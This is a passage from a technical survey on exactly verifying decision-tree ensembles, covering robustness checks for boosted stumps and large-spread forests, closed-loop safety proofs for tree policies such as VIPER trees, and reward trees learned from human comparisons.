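The checkers described so far accept any ensemble, so none of them can avoid the worst case that Kantchelian and colleagues identified. A developer who controls the training can instead train only ensembles whose structure makes the check easy. Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues call this approach verifiable learning in *Verifiable Learning for Robust Tree Ensembles* (2023). The restriction may reduce accuracy somewhat.

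### Boosted stumps

A stump is a tree with one test and two leaves. In the running example, T1 is the sum of two stumps. One contributes 2 when h > 5 and 0 otherwise, and the other contributes 1 when r ≤ 4 and −3 otherwise. T2 is not a sum of stumps, because its extra bonus for r > 7 applies only to long responses.

Grouping the stumps by feature turns the ensemble into a sum of step functions, one for each feature:

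F(x) = g₁(x₁) + g₂(x₂) + … + g_d(x_d)

Under L∞, each feature can change by up to ε independently of the others, so the lowest output near x is the sum of each gⱼ's lowest value between xⱼ − ε and xⱼ + ε. *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks* (Andriushchenko and Hein, 2019) uses this to check robustness exactly. For T stumps, the check takes time proportional to T log T because it sorts the thresholds.

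Suppose we simplify the reward by keeping T1 and replacing T2 with a stump worth 2 when l > 6 and 0 otherwise. The response h = 8, r = 3, l = 7 has a reward of 2 + 1 + 2 = 5. If every feature can change by up to 1.5, h stays above 5, but r can pass 4 and l can fall to 6. The lowest reward is 2 − 3 + 0 = −1, so the response is not robust.

The same calculation works during training. Andriushchenko and Hein choose each new stump to reduce the loss on the worst allowed version of each training example, rather than on the example itself. Once a stump's test is fixed, this worst-case loss is a convex function of its two leaf values, so the method can find the best values without approximating the loss. Robust error is the share of test inputs that the model gets wrong, either unchanged or after some allowed change. In telling a 2 from a 6, when every pixel could change by up to 0.3, the robust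 error fell from 99.9% for ordinary stumps to 9.2% for stumps trained this way. The error on unchanged images rose from 1.7% to 3.0%.

### Training deeper trees against a bound

The worst case no longer separates by feature for deeper trees. Andriushchenko and Hein therefore trained them against the simple bound that adds up each tree's separate worst case. The table compares this bound with the exact robust error for trees of depth 4:

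| Dataset | Change | Ordinary: exact | Ordinary: bound | Robust: exact | Robust: bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.3 | 81.0% | 81.8% | 6.6% | 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2% | 61.7% | 35.7% | 35.7% |
| Cod-RNA (genetics) | 0.025 | 37.6% | 47.1% | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| MNIST, 2 or 6 | 0.3 | 89.6% | 100% | 3.8% | 4.1% |

Training against the bound also made the bound nearly exact, so a developer who trains this way can often use the quick bound and run the exact solver only on the few inputs the bound does not settle. With this training, the error on unchanged inputs stayed at 0.7% for the breast cancer dataset but rose from 22.7% to 27.3% for the diabetes dataset.

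The thresholds help explain the gain in robustness. More than 80% of the pixels in MNIST are 0 or 1. The ordinary model's thresholds were often close to those values, so a tiny change to a pixel could cross them, while almost all of the robust model's thresholds were between 0.3 and 0.7.

### Stumps under other norms

*On ℓp-norm Robustness of Ensemble Decision Stumps and Trees* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2020) studies norms that limit the combined change across all features. Suppose the response is again h = 8, r = 3, l = 7, but the L1 norm limits the total change to 1.5. That change can move r past 4 or l down to 6, but not both, so the reward never falls below 1 and the response is robust. Adding the separate minima still gives −1, which is now only a loose lower bound.

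Finding the exact minimum is a form of the knapsack problem, which asks for the most valuable set of items within a weight limit. Crossing a threshold uses some of the budget and lowers the output, and the attacker wants the largest total decrease the budget allows. Wang and colleagues proved by reduction from knapsack that the exact check is NP-complete for stumps under every Lp norm with finite p above 0, including L1 and L2. The check is easy under L0 because changing any feature uses the same amount of the budget. The checker computes the largest decrease available from each feature, sorts these and adds up the largest ones.

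For the hard norms, the method divides the attacker's budget into small steps and processes the features one at a time, recording the lowest output possible for each amount of budget used. Rounding always favours the attacker, so a proof of robustness remains valid. On ensembles of 20 stumps, the method was 40 to 120 times faster than the mixed-integer program under L1, and its certified error was at most 0.1 percentage points above the exact figure.

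These stumps had been trained for robustness under L∞, and that robustness did not always carry over to L0. When an attacker could change any one feature by any amount, the robust error was 26% for the digits 2 and 6, 96% for breast cancer and 100% for diabetes. A developer therefore has to choose the norm before training.

For deeper trees, Wang and colleagues also extended Chen and colleagues' merging method to these norms. For each group of leaves, the checker also measures the distance from the input to the region the leaves share.

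### Large-spread ensembles

Calzavara and colleagues allow trees of any depth but restrict their thresholds. Let k be the largest change to guard against. An ensemble is large-spread if any two thresholds for the same feature in different trees are more than 2k apart:

|θ − θ′| > 2k

Thresholds within one tree can be as close together as necessary.

An attacker can change a feature's value xᵢ only to values between xᵢ − k and xᵢ + k. This interval has width 2k, so it cannot contain thresholds from two different trees. Each feature can affect at most one tree's path, so attacks on different trees change different features. The attacker can combine these attacks without one undoing another, provided the total change stays within k.

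In the running example, risk is the only feature that both trees test, with thresholds at 4 and 7, so R is large-spread for any k below 1.5. With k = 2, a response with r = 5.5 could reach either threshold, but getting the highest value from T1 would require lowering r to 4, and getting it from T2 would require raising r above 7. The spread condition rules out such conflicts, which make the general problem hard.

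The condition also limits how many trees can share a feature. If ratings run from 0 to 10 and k = 1, at most five trees can test the same rating, so a reward model with three ratings can have at most 15 trees. The limit matters much less for models with hundreds of features, which are also the hardest for general checkers.

### Majority votes and sums

The 2023 paper covers ensembles in which each tree votes for a class and the majority wins. For an input that the ensemble classifies correctly, the check has three steps:

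1. For each tree, find the smallest change that makes it vote for the wrong class.
2. Sort these changes by size and keep just enough of the smallest to form a majority.
3. Combine their sizes and compare the result with k.

The sizes of the changes add up under L0 and L1. Under L2, the combined size is the square root of the sum of their squares, and under L∞ it is the largest size. Suppose changes of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, each to a single feature, flip the votes of three of five trees, and no allowed change flips the other two. The combined size is 1.1 under L1, 0.7 under L2 and 0.6 under L∞. With k = 1, the ensemble is robust only under L1.

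For m trees with N nodes in total, the check takes time proportional to N + m log m under any of these norms. Choosing the trees whose votes take the smallest perturbations to flip is optimal because every vote counts equally.

*Verifiable Boosted Tree Ensembles* (Calzavara, Cazzaro and colleagues, 2025) extended the method to sums of scores, the form a reward model takes. Under L∞, the worst case for a large-spread ensemble is exactly the sum of the individual trees' worst cases, and computing it takes time proportional to N.

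Under L1 or L2, the knapsack problem returns. One tree may need a large change that moves the score a lot, and another a small change that moves it only slightly, so the trees that need the smallest changes are no longer always the best targets. Calzavara and colleagues proved that the check is NP-hard even for large-spread ensembles. In their proof, each tree uses a different feature, so the spread condition holds automatically.

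They solve these cases with a table that records the largest change in score for each number of trees and each budget. The running time is pseudo-polynomial, meaning it grows with the numerical value of the budget, which can be exponential in its number of digits. Rounding the distances down and the budget up keeps the table small and the proofs sound, but may cause false alarms.

The published NP-hardness theorem also covers L0. That part is doubtful, because an L0 budget never needs to exceed the total number of features, so the same algorithm takes polynomial time.

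| Model | L∞ | L1 and L2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single tree | polynomial | polynomial |
| Boosted stumps | polynomial | NP-complete |
| Large-spread, majority vote | polynomial | polynomial |
| Large-spread, boosted | polynomial | NP-hard, pseudo-polynomial algorithm |
| Unrestricted ensemble | NP-complete | NP-complete |

### Accuracy lost and time gained

Calzavara and colleagues found that any two trees in an ordinary random forest violated the large-spread condition, because the trees reuse the same important features and thresholds. Their 2023 method therefore trains more trees than needed, selects those with few conflicts, and randomly moves the conflicting thresholds apart.

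This sometimes lowered accuracy a lot. For 101 trees of depth 6 and the largest changes tested, accuracy fell from 98% to 88% on malware, from 94% to 85% on web spam and from 96% to 92% on images of clothing. It stayed at 99% on the digits 2 and 6.

The boosted version lost much less accuracy. It modifies the LightGBM library so that each new tree avoids thresholds too close to those of earlier trees, and later trees can compensate for the restrictions on earlier ones. Under L∞, accuracy matched that of ordinary boosting on the clothing, digit and spam datasets. Under L0 and L1, it fell by at most three percentage points.

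For voting, the large-spread checker took 129 seconds on the whole digit test set. Silva, checking an ordinary forest of the same size, took 14,448 seconds and left 190 images undecided. The table gives times for 500 inputs and boosted ensembles, again comparing large-spread models with ordinary ones of the same size:

| Dataset | Norm and k | General checker | Large-spread checker |
|---|---|---|---|
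| Clothing | L∞, 0.015 | Silva, 3,448 s | 4 s |
| Web spam | L∞, 0.0008 | Silva, 2,142 s | 4 s |
| Digits | L∞, 0.01 | Silva, 1 s | 13 s |
| Clothing | L1, 0.15 | MILP, 39 s | 4 s |
| Web spam | L0, 3 features | MILP, 902 s | 2 s |

A general checker can be faster on an easy model, as the results on digits show. The restricted structure guarantees that the check will finish quickly, which matters most when the general tool fails. With a limit of ten seconds per input, Silva could establish only that the best ordinary spam model was robust on between 61% and 97% of inputs. The exact figure for the large-spread model was 96%.

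These tests used small changes, whereas Andriushchenko and Hein allowed each pixel to change by up to 0.3. With k = 0.3, a large-spread ensemble could use each pixel in at most two trees.

### What robust training costs

Most methods for training robust trees do not aim to make checking easier. Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025), in *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, compared eight training methods, not including large-spread ensembles, on six datasets. For each dataset, they chose the size of change that lowered an ordinary random forest's accuracy by about a tenth. The table gives median results for a fraud-detection dataset, where robust accuracy is the share of inputs that the model classifies correctly under every allowed change:

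| Model | Accuracy | Robust accuracy | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary forest | 77% | 10% | 0.3 s |
| Ordinary boosting | 76% | 3% | 2.2 s |
| Groot forest | 77% | 76% | 2.5 s |
| Robustly boosted stumps | 78% | 78% | 2,823 s |

Groot chooses each split by its worst-case effect and evaluates each candidate in constant time. Stumps trained with Andriushchenko and Hein's method were slightly more robust here but took over a thousand times longer to train. Another method, Treant, did not finish on any of the three larger datasets within 48 hours. High robust accuracy can also be misleading, because a model becomes more robust if it usually predicts the most common class.

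Models that trained quickly could still be slow to check. Groot forests took 10 to 100 times longer to check than to train, while the stumps took about a tenth as long to check as to train. Gerlach and colleagues used a general mixed-integer solver for every model, so the difference would probably be larger with a dedicated stump checker. They could not separate the effect of the training method from that of model size, because the models from each method differed in depth and number of trees. Checking time also matters during development, because tuning for robustness requires checking every candidate model.

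Training a large-spread voting forest took up to 1,835 seconds with 101 trees on the spam data, but at most 145 seconds with 75 trees on any dataset.

### From one input to the whole domain

All these experiments concern local robustness, and Calzavara and colleagues leave global properties to future work. They took three global requirements for spam detectors from earlier research, but checked them only around each test input. One requirement limits how much the score can change when a single feature that spammers can cheaply alter is set to any value. Every test input met all three requirements, but that doesn't prove that other inputs would.

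Boosted stumps make several global checks easy. The highest output over a box of inputs is the sum of the highest values that the step functions gⱼ take in that box. The output is monotone in a feature exactly when that feature's step function is monotone in the same direction, which some boosting libraries can enforce during training. The most that a set of features can shift the score is the sum of the ranges of their step functions, although deciding whether those features can flip a decision is hard even for stumps.

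The large-spread condition does not help in the same way, because it separates trees only for changes of up to k. For example, R is large-spread for k = 1, but adding the highest values of T1 and T2 gives 5 instead of the true maximum of 4.

The exception is an ensemble in which no two trees share a feature. Every combination of leaves is possible, so the trees' separate maxima add up to the ensemble's exact global maximum over any box. The spread condition for L0 requires that trees share no features, because an L0 attacker can move a changed feature across any threshold. The boosted models that Calzavara and colleagues trained for L0 therefore allow exact global output bounds, and they lost at most three percentage points of accuracy.

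## Decision-tree policies: from single decisions to whole runs, 2018 to 2026

The checks described so far evaluate a model's output on one input or compare its outputs on two. Whether a policy is safe usually depends on where a sequence of actions leads, so a checker also needs a model of the environment. Researchers first proved properties of whole runs for small single trees and have since extended the proofs to continuous time and to ensembles of up to 30 trees.

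### An invariant and its assumptions

Take the earlier policy that adds or subtracts 1, with its threshold moved from 5 to 0:

x′ = x + 1 if x ≤ 0, and x′ = x − 1 otherwise

As before, checking one step is enough to cover all future steps. The first leaf moves [−1, 0] to [0, 1], and the second moves (0, 1] to (−1, 0]. Both results lie inside [−1, 1], so that interval is an invariant, meaning that a run that enters it never leaves.

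Finding a suitable set is harder than checking one. The interval [−0.5, 0.5] is not an invariant, because 0 moves to 1, yet every run that starts in that interval stays in [−1, 1]. A failed check therefore rules out one candidate set but does not show that the policy is unsafe. Without a candidate, a checker can calculate the reachable states step by step, but the proof covers only those steps unless the checker finds that no new states appear.

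The proof also depends on the environment behaving as the model assumes. If each action moves the state by 1.1 instead, the policy takes 0 to 1.1, which is outside the interval. A checker can allow for such errors by including them in the model, for example by letting the step size take any value from 0.9 to 1.1 at each step. The first leaf then moves [−1.1, 0] into [−0.2, 1.1], and the second moves (0, 1.1] into (−1.1, 0.2], so [−1.1, 1.1] is an invariant. This interval is slightly wider than the original, but the proof holds in many more environments. Most methods for verifying learned policies assume that the dynamics are known or accurately approximated, and Marzari and colleagues list the mismatch between models and real systems among the field's open problems.

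### How VIPER copies a network into a tree

Reinforcement learning usually produces a neural network. VIPER, the method that Bastani and colleagues introduced in 2018, trains a decision tree to imitate one. Recordings of the network in action are not enough for this, because the tree's small mistakes lead to states that the network never visits and the recordings do not cover. VIPER therefore builds on DAgger, an imitation method that collects examples where the imitator goes. Each round has four steps:

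1. The current tree controls the system, and VIPER records the states it visits. In the first round, the network is in control.
2. The network labels each state with the action it would take there.
3. VIPER adds these examples to those from earlier rounds and draws a weighted sample from the whole collection.
4. A standard tree-learning algorithm trains a new tree on the sample.

After the last round, VIPER keeps the tree that does best in validation.

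The weights are what VIPER adds to DAgger. Let Q(s, a) be the total reward expected from taking action a in state s and following the network afterwards, and let V(s) be the value of following the network from the start. The weight of a state is

V(s) − min Q(s, a)

where the minimum is over all actions. This is how much the worst possible action would cost. Suppose that in a ball game every action is worth 20 while the ball is far away. Those states get a weight of 0. If the ball is about to pass the paddle, the network's action may be worth 20 and the worst action 5, so the weight is 15. The tree then uses its limited number of tests on the states where a mistake is expensive.

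On the Atari game Pong, VIPER needed a 769-node tree to get a perfect score, while DAgger without the weights needed 7,967 nodes. Computing a robustness radius took under 3 seconds for the smaller tree and 36 to 40 seconds for the larger one.

### Pong and cart-pole

Bastani and colleagues had no model of Atari Pong's dynamics, so they could check only single decisions. They computed the tree's exact robustness radius at five states. For comparison, they ran Reluplex, a solver for neural networks, on a neural policy with the same inputs. Reluplex took 12 to 649 seconds on four of the states and did not finish within an hour on the fifth.

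The researchers proved a property of whole runs for a simpler version of Pong, in which a wall replaces the opponent. The state consists of the ball's position and velocity and the paddle's position. VIPER produced a tree with 31 nodes that played perfectly. They wanted to prove that a ball starting in the upper half of the screen always returns there within 40 steps. The same argument applies again after each return, so a proof covering 40 steps is enough for a game of any length. They encoded the tree and the ball's motion as a formula for the SMT solver Z3.

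Z3 found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can oscillate and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two fixes, adding a test at the top of the tree that selects a safer action in the faulty region and making the paddle one unit longer. With either change, Z3 proved that the policy never loses. Each check took just under 5 seconds.

The second system was cart-pole, in which a cart moves sideways to balance a pole. A tree with one test and two leaves achieved a perfect reward, and Z3 proved in 1.5 seconds that the pole stays up. This proof is much weaker than the one for Pong because it covers only ten steps and replaces the nonlinear equations of motion with a linear approximation.

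Bastani and colleagues also proved that a cart-pole policy is stable, meaning the system returns to rest from any state in some region around the resting point. Neither their first tree nor the network it copied had this property, since a policy can keep the pole from falling and still let it sway forever. For the stability proof, they trained another tree, with linear formulas in its leaves instead of constant actions, to imitate a classical controller. The proof took 3.9 seconds and covers all states in which every variable is within 0.03 of zero. It too relies on an approximation of the dynamics, here a degree-5 polynomial.

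Checks limited to ten steps can miss later failures. König and colleagues trained 21 new cart-pole trees with VIPER and found that 20 could fail before step 200. Three of the 21 had near-perfect average rewards and passed a ten-step check, but at least two of these failed later. One failed from only 12 of 100 million sampled starting states, so an ordinary test of a thousand runs would almost certainly have missed the problem.

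### Nonlinear dynamics in continuous time

Many controllers choose an action at fixed intervals while the physical system moves continuously, so checking safety only at those decision times can miss a violation between them. For example, if someone throws a ball upwards and catches it at the same height one second later, a check at only those two moments would miss that it rose about 1.2 metres in between.

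In 2023, Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, in *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time*, presented the first algorithm that handles this case directly. It starts with a set of possible states and follows that set through one control period at a time:

1. Send the set down the tree. If every state in it goes the same way at a test, follow that branch. Otherwise, split the set at the threshold and follow both branches.
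2. For each piece, calculate one set that contains every state the system can pass through during the period, and another that contains every state it can be in at the end.
3. Check the first set for unsafe states, and start the next period from the second.

With nonlinear dynamics, a box of states usually turns into a curved shape. The algorithm encloses this shape in a Taylor model, a polynomial plus an interval that bounds its error. Because this enclosure includes the error, a proof holds for the original equations, whereas Bastani and colleagues' cart-pole proofs hold only for approximations of them. As with other abstractions, the algorithm may still fail to prove a true property.

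Trees complicate this kind of analysis because they can give opposite actions on the two sides of a threshold, so a set of states that straddles it splits into two pieces that move apart. Under a neural controller with continuous actions, a small set usually stays together because similar states get similar actions. With a tree of L leaves and k control periods, the algorithm may have to follow as many as Lᵏ sets. In practice, most sets go down a single branch, and Schilling and colleagues found that the amount of computation depended mainly on how often a set straddled a threshold, not on the size of the tree.

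| System | Nodes in tree | Property proved | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor | 177 | reaches the end of a corridor without leaving it | 84 s |
| Cart-pole | 5 | keeps the pole near upright forever | 15 s |
| Acrobot (two-link pendulum) | 7 | swings its tip to a target height | 101 s |
| Acrobot, second tree | 9 | swings its tip to a target height | 113 s |
| Mountain car (discrete time) | 9 | reaches the top of the hill | 7 s |

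The paper also gives a time of 6.5 minutes for the quadrotor. Either figure compares well with the time needed to verify the neural policy that the tree imitates. For that policy, other researchers had split the starting states into 16 subsets, each of which took 10 to 59 minutes.

The cart-pole result has no time limit because the algorithm eventually found no new states. The conference slides by Schilling and colleagues show a cart-pole tree of this size. It pushes the cart in one direction if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and in the other direction otherwise. It makes this decision 50 times per second. In a preliminary attempt, the method failed on a harder version of the task in which the pole starts out hanging down.

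Schilling and colleagues proved that whether a tree-controlled system reaches its goal without an error is undecidable when there is no time limit, meaning that no algorithm can settle every case. With a limit, the problem is PSPACE-complete, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. Both results hold even if each action only moves the state in a fixed direction at a fixed speed. The problem is hard because the tree runs in a loop and the state can store information from one step to the next, which allows a tree and a very simple environment to simulate a computer.

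### Predicate abstraction for ensembles

An ensemble policy scores each action by summing the outputs of several trees, then picks the action with the highest score. It can have far too many combinations of leaves to follow one by one over many steps. In *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction*, Jain, Cascioli and colleagues instead choose a set of true-or-false statements about states, called predicates, and group states for which the same predicates are true. They link group A to group B if the policy can move at least one state in A to a state in B. If no path of links leads from a group containing a starting state to a group containing an unsafe state, the policy is safe for any number of steps.

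The earlier example policy adds 1 to x when x ≤ 0 and subtracts 1 otherwise. Suppose that runs start in [−1, 1] and that states with 2 < x ≤ 3 are unsafe. With "2 < x ≤ 3" as the only predicate, there are two groups, one safe and one unsafe. The safe group contains x = 3.5, which the policy moves to 2.5, so a link leads from the safe group to the unsafe one. This path is spurious because no run reaches 3.5. The checker cannot reproduce the path with real states, so it adds a predicate such as x ≤ 2. All starting states are now in the group with x ≤ 2. The policy moves every state in that group to 1 or below, so no path from there leads to the unsafe group, which completes the proof.

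To find the links, the checker tests whether the policy chooses a given action in some state in A and that action leads to B. Jain and colleagues send these queries to Veritas, which searches for the input that gives the action its largest lead over the other actions. Veritas accepts only boxes as constraints, but planning problems contain conditions that link several variables, such as y = x + 3. They encode these conditions as additional trees for that action. These trees add 0 where the condition holds and a large negative value where it does not, so the action can never have the highest score in a state that violates the condition. The number of added trees can grow exponentially with the number of variables in a condition, but planning conditions usually involve only a few.

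The tests covered block stacking, package delivery, a parts-logistics problem from Airbus and a robot that must not drive into walls. The policies had 5 to 30 trees with depths from 4 to 15, and each imitated a neural network. Replacing Veritas with Z3 or the MILP solver Gurobi made the method at least ten times slower on all but the smallest problems. Most ensembles reached the goal about as often as the networks they imitated, and nearly all were faster to verify. For some, the proof took seconds, while verification of the corresponding network was still unfinished after 12 hours.

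The advantage over general verification software was less clear. Jain and colleagues also translated the ensembles for nuXmv, a standard tool with several algorithms. Its version of predicate abstraction ran out of memory on every problem, and none of its algorithms could handle the robot. But other nuXmv algorithms were faster than predicate abstraction with Veritas on some of the delivery and logistics problems.

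### Symbolic search with decision diagrams

If every state variable is a whole number within a fixed range, there are finitely many states, and a checker can try to find all the reachable ones. There are usually too many to list individually. *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search* (Schubert and Höller, 2026) represents whole sets of states as binary decision diagrams. Each state becomes a string of bits, with four bits for a variable that ranges from 0 to 10. The diagram tests the bits in a fixed order and ends in 1 if the state is in the set and 0 otherwise. Merging identical parts can make the diagram small even when the set is huge.

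The search begins with the set of all starting states. At each step, it stops with a counterexample if the current set contains an unsafe state. Otherwise it removes states that have reached the goal, divides the rest according to the action the policy chooses, and calculates all their successors at once. The policy is safe if a step finds no new states.

The most computationally demanding step is working out where the ensemble chooses each action. Schubert and Höller first did this for the entire state space in advance. One technique goes through the combinations of leaves and stops early when no other action can overtake the leading one. For example, if action A leads action B by 13 points and the remaining trees can close the gap by at most 12, B cannot overtake A. A second technique adds up the trees as diagrams whose end points hold scores instead of 0 or 1. This also works incrementally,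 with the checker adding up the scores at each step only for the states the search has just reached.

The table shows some of the harder problems, with times in seconds. A dash means the method exceeded 12 hours or 4 gigabytes of memory. In the block problems, some policies observe the cost of each action and others do not.

| Problem and policy | Trees, depth | Best method computed in advance | Incremental | Predicate abstraction |
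|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 blocks, boosted, sees costs | 20, 8 | – | 138 | 3,153 |
| 6 blocks, forest, sees costs | 10, 10 | 430 | 12 | 2,118 |
| 8 blocks, boosted, no costs | 30, 8 | – | 1,459 | 12,140 |
| 8 blocks, forest, no costs | 30, 15 | 4,339 | – | – |
| 8 blocks, boosted, sees costs | 20, 8 | – | – | – |
| Delivery, forest | 20, 15 | 3,472 | – | – |
| Airbus logistics, forest | 20, 6 | – | 4 | 26 |

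Of 30 policies, the incremental method settled 27 and predicate abstraction 26. Computing the regions in advance settled two that both missed, so it is worth trying several methods. Only the policy in the fifth row remains undecided, although the incremental search proved it cannot reach an unsafe state within 28 steps. These ensembles are small compared with the hundreds of trees that robustness checkers handle, and the search does not apply to continuous variables such as the robot's sensor readings.

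### Repairing a policy after an unsafe verdict

A counterexample shows that a policy is unsafe but not which of its decisions to change. A car may crash several seconds after the mistake that made the crash unavoidable. *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, by Cascioli, Jain and colleagues, defines a fault as a decision that can take the system from a state where some policy could still guarantee safety to one where none can. The method looks for unsafe runs by random testing and locates the faults in them. It then solves a mixed-integer program to find the smallest change to the leaf values that alters the faulty decisions. If the existing trees cannot separate two faulty states, the method adds a tree that does. When random testing finds no more faults, a verifier checks the repaired policy.

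The method started from policies with 20 trees of depth 5. The final policy was provably safe in six of the 21 problems reported. In most of the others, the share of unsafe starting states fell, often to zero in the sample, but the verifier ran out of time or memory. This happened on all three problems with continuous variables. For one logistics problem, the original policy was unsafe from every starting state, and the repaired policy was provably safe and always reached the goal. A block-stacking policy also became provably safe, but the share of its runs that reached the goal fell from 92% to 78% because the repair made it loop. A policy that does nothing can satisfy a safety property, so a developer also has to check for progress.

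VESPA, which König and colleagues published in November 2026, uses counterexamples to train single trees further. When its verifier finds a set of states that leaves the safe region, VESPA traces the set back through earlier steps. Half of the new training runs start from those earlier states, where the policy still has time to act differently.

On a mountain-car task, none of the 12 original policies could be proved to reach the goal from every starting position within 200 steps. VESPA produced a policy that could in 53 of 60 attempts. The same procedure without counterexamples succeeded in 46, so repeated training and checking accounted for much of the benefit. On cart-pole, VESPA raised the average number of provably safe steps from 64 to at least 93, compared with at least 85 without counterexamples. It never reached the target of 200, usually because the verifier ran out of memory. These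 trees had a depth of 7 and could split the reachable states far more often than the five-node tree that Schilling and colleagues proved safe forever. The average reward also fell, from 496 to 423 out of 500.

Neural policies face the same obstacle. In a July 2026 survey, Marzari and colleagues name scalability as the main bottleneck for verifying whole runs. Only three of the tools they compare reason about more than one step. They also found no standard benchmarks for multi-step proofs, which makes it hard to compare verification times from different papers.

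### Whether a verified tree makes the network safe

VIPER's trees can match a network's performance, but a proof that the tree is safe does not establish that the network is. A safety proof covers every reachable state, so even if the two agree almost everywhere, a single disagreement can invalidate the proof for the network. If a tree and a network agree on 99% of decisions and their disagreements are independent, they will disagree at least once in 63% of runs with 100 decisions, and after that they may be in different states.

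In the experiments, some faults appeared only in the trees and others only in the network they imitated. In the simplified Pong game, the tree had a fault that the network did not, and Bastani and colleagues note that they could not tell whether the network had others. In the robot problem, Jain and colleagues proved that ensembles were safe although the network they imitated was not. The ensembles turned in the last step before the wall while the network drove on, a difference the researchers attributed to chance. VIPER also has no theoretical guarantee that the tree will match the network. Bastani and colleagues proved a bound on the expected reward lost through imitation, but only for models trained with a convex loss. Decision trees do not meet this condition, so VIPER relies on a heuristic.

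Transferring the proof from the tree to the network requires showing that both choose the same action in every state the tree can reach. That means verifying the network, which using the tree was meant to avoid. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) describes an exact conversion from a neural controller to a tree, which does allow the proof to transfer. However, a network's decision boundaries are usually slanted, so an equivalent tree generally has to test weighted combinations of features, and methods based on boxes no longer apply directly.

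The simplest solution is to deploy the tree instead of the network, though this may reduce performance on difficult tasks. For a simulated running robot, VIPER's tree had 9,757 nodes and earned a reward of 4,014, compared with 4,189 for the network. Bastani and colleagues did not verify this tree. Even for a deployed tree, a closed-loop proof covers only the stated safety property in the modelled environment. It does not show that the reward used in training was a good one.

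## Reward trees learned from human preferences, 2021 to 2026

In 2021, Bewley and Lecue introduced a way to learn the reward as a decision tree from people's comparisons of behaviour, so that a developer can read what the agent is rewarded for. The learned reward is a single small tree, which is the easiest kind of model to check exactly.

### From comparisons to leaf rewards

The data are trajectories, which record an agent's states and actions over one episode. A person watches two trajectories at a time and picks the better one. The learning method must turn these choices into a reward for each time step. *Reward Learning with Trees* (Bewley, Lawry and colleagues, 2022) refined the original four-stage procedure.

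The first stage estimates a return, or total reward, for each whole trajectory. If gᵢ and gⱼ are the returns of trajectories i and j, the model assumes

P(j is preferred to i) = 1 / (1 + exp(gᵢ − gⱼ))

When two options have equal returns, each has a 50% probability of being chosen, and a lead of 2 raises the higher option's probability to 88%. The method fits the returns that make the observed choices most probable.

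The second stage divides each return evenly over the trajectory's time steps. A leaf's reward is the average of these values over the steps in its box. For example, suppose trajectories A and B each have ten steps, and A has a return of 30 and B a return of 10. A leaf with six steps from A and two from B gets a reward of (6 × 3 + 2 × 1) / 8 = 2.5.

In the third stage, the tree grows from a single leaf. The method tries every leaf, feature and candidate threshold, and adds the test that most reduces the number of comparisons the tree gets wrong. Bewley and Lecue had used the standard rule for regression trees, which minimises the variation within leaves. The last stage removes tests one by one until only the root is left, and keeps the version with the lowest sum of error and a small penalty per leaf.

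Most of the experiments run in rounds. In each round, the agent trains on the current tree and produces new trajectories, the person compares some of them with older ones, and the method updates the tree.

Each leaf reward is an average of per-step values in the data, so no state, however unusual, can receive more than the highest of those values. This bound requires no solver, but it does not stop the wrong states from receiving that much. Dividing each return evenly among its steps makes such errors likely, because a step that came before a success without contributing to it gets as much credit as the step that caused it.

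### Four simulated tasks and 62 participants

Bewley and Lecue tested the method on a pendulum, a lunar lander, a maze with food and lava, and a robot car that has to drive around obstacles to reach a goal. Each task used 600 to 620 comparisons, about an hour of one person's time. When a program made the comparisons using the task's true reward, the pendulum and car agents did as well as agents trained on that reward directly, and the other two did slightly worse. The reward tree learned for the maze had nine leaves.

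The researchers then asked 62 people to compare ten pairs of recordings for each task. The resulting trees worked almost as well for the pendulum and the lander, but not for the maze or the car. The car's tree gave its highest reward within 1.16 units of the goal, as intended. It also penalised leaving a narrow corridor along the car's starting direction. Inside that corridor, it rewarded the car for facing away from the goal when the goal was at least 5.84 units away. In the recordings, successful cars had often turned away from the goal to get round an obstacle, while many unsuccessful ones had driven straight at the goal and got stuck.

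Bewley and Lecue diagnosed this fault by reading a reward tree that had produced bad policies. An exact check could have found it before training by finding two inputs that differ only in the bearing to the goal, where the one facing away reaches a leaf with a higher reward. But someone would first have had to specify that facing the goal must never earn less than facing away.

Exact checks can also reject trees that look right. In one successful maze run, the box with the highest reward began at x = 7.95 and y = 8.06, while the food area began at 8 in both directions. A requirement that only positions in the food area receive the highest reward fails at x = 7.97 and y = 9, which is inside the box but outside the food area. Learned thresholds depend on which states occurred in the data, so a useful requirement needs to allow a margin of error at the boundaries.

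### Flying a jet

For a harder test, Bewley and colleagues used a simulator in which an agent flies a jet relative to a second aircraft. The agent has to join it in formation (Follow), pursue it through erratic turns (Chase), or approach a runway (Land). *Learning Interpretable Models of Aircraft Handling Behaviour*, from 2023, presents the same experiments as a step towards capturing the judgement of expert pilots. No pilots took part, however. A program made all the comparisons from hand-written rewards, such as this one for Chase:

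R = −(|distance − 20| + 10 × line-of-sight error + 5 × roll + 100 if altitude < 50)

The method could choose among 30 features and had 1,000 comparisons of 200 trajectories. The table gives the median regret over ten repeats. A regret of 0 means the agent did as well as one with direct access to the true reward, and 1 means it did no better than random actions.

| Task | Neural network | Tree, new growth rule | Tree, 2021 growth rule |
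|---|---|---|---|
| Follow | 0.000 | 0.120 | 0.284 |
| Chase | −0.030 | 0.040 | 0.126 |
| Land | 0.014 | 0.050 | 0.062 |

The networks did best on every task, but trees grown with the new rule came fairly close with only about 20 leaves. The gap was largest on Follow, where the true reward is a weighted sum that a tree can only approximate in steps. Bewley and colleagues suggest that trees do relatively better as the true reward becomes less linear, though three tasks are too few to establish this.

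The trees tolerated scarce or incorrect data about as well as the networks. A quarter of the comparisons was enough to avoid a major loss in performance, and performance held up until about 20% of the comparisons were wrong. On Follow and Land, the trees with the new rule predicted the comparisons more accurately than the networks but led to worse policies, so a reward that better predicts people's choices does not always train a better policy.

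### What these studies verified

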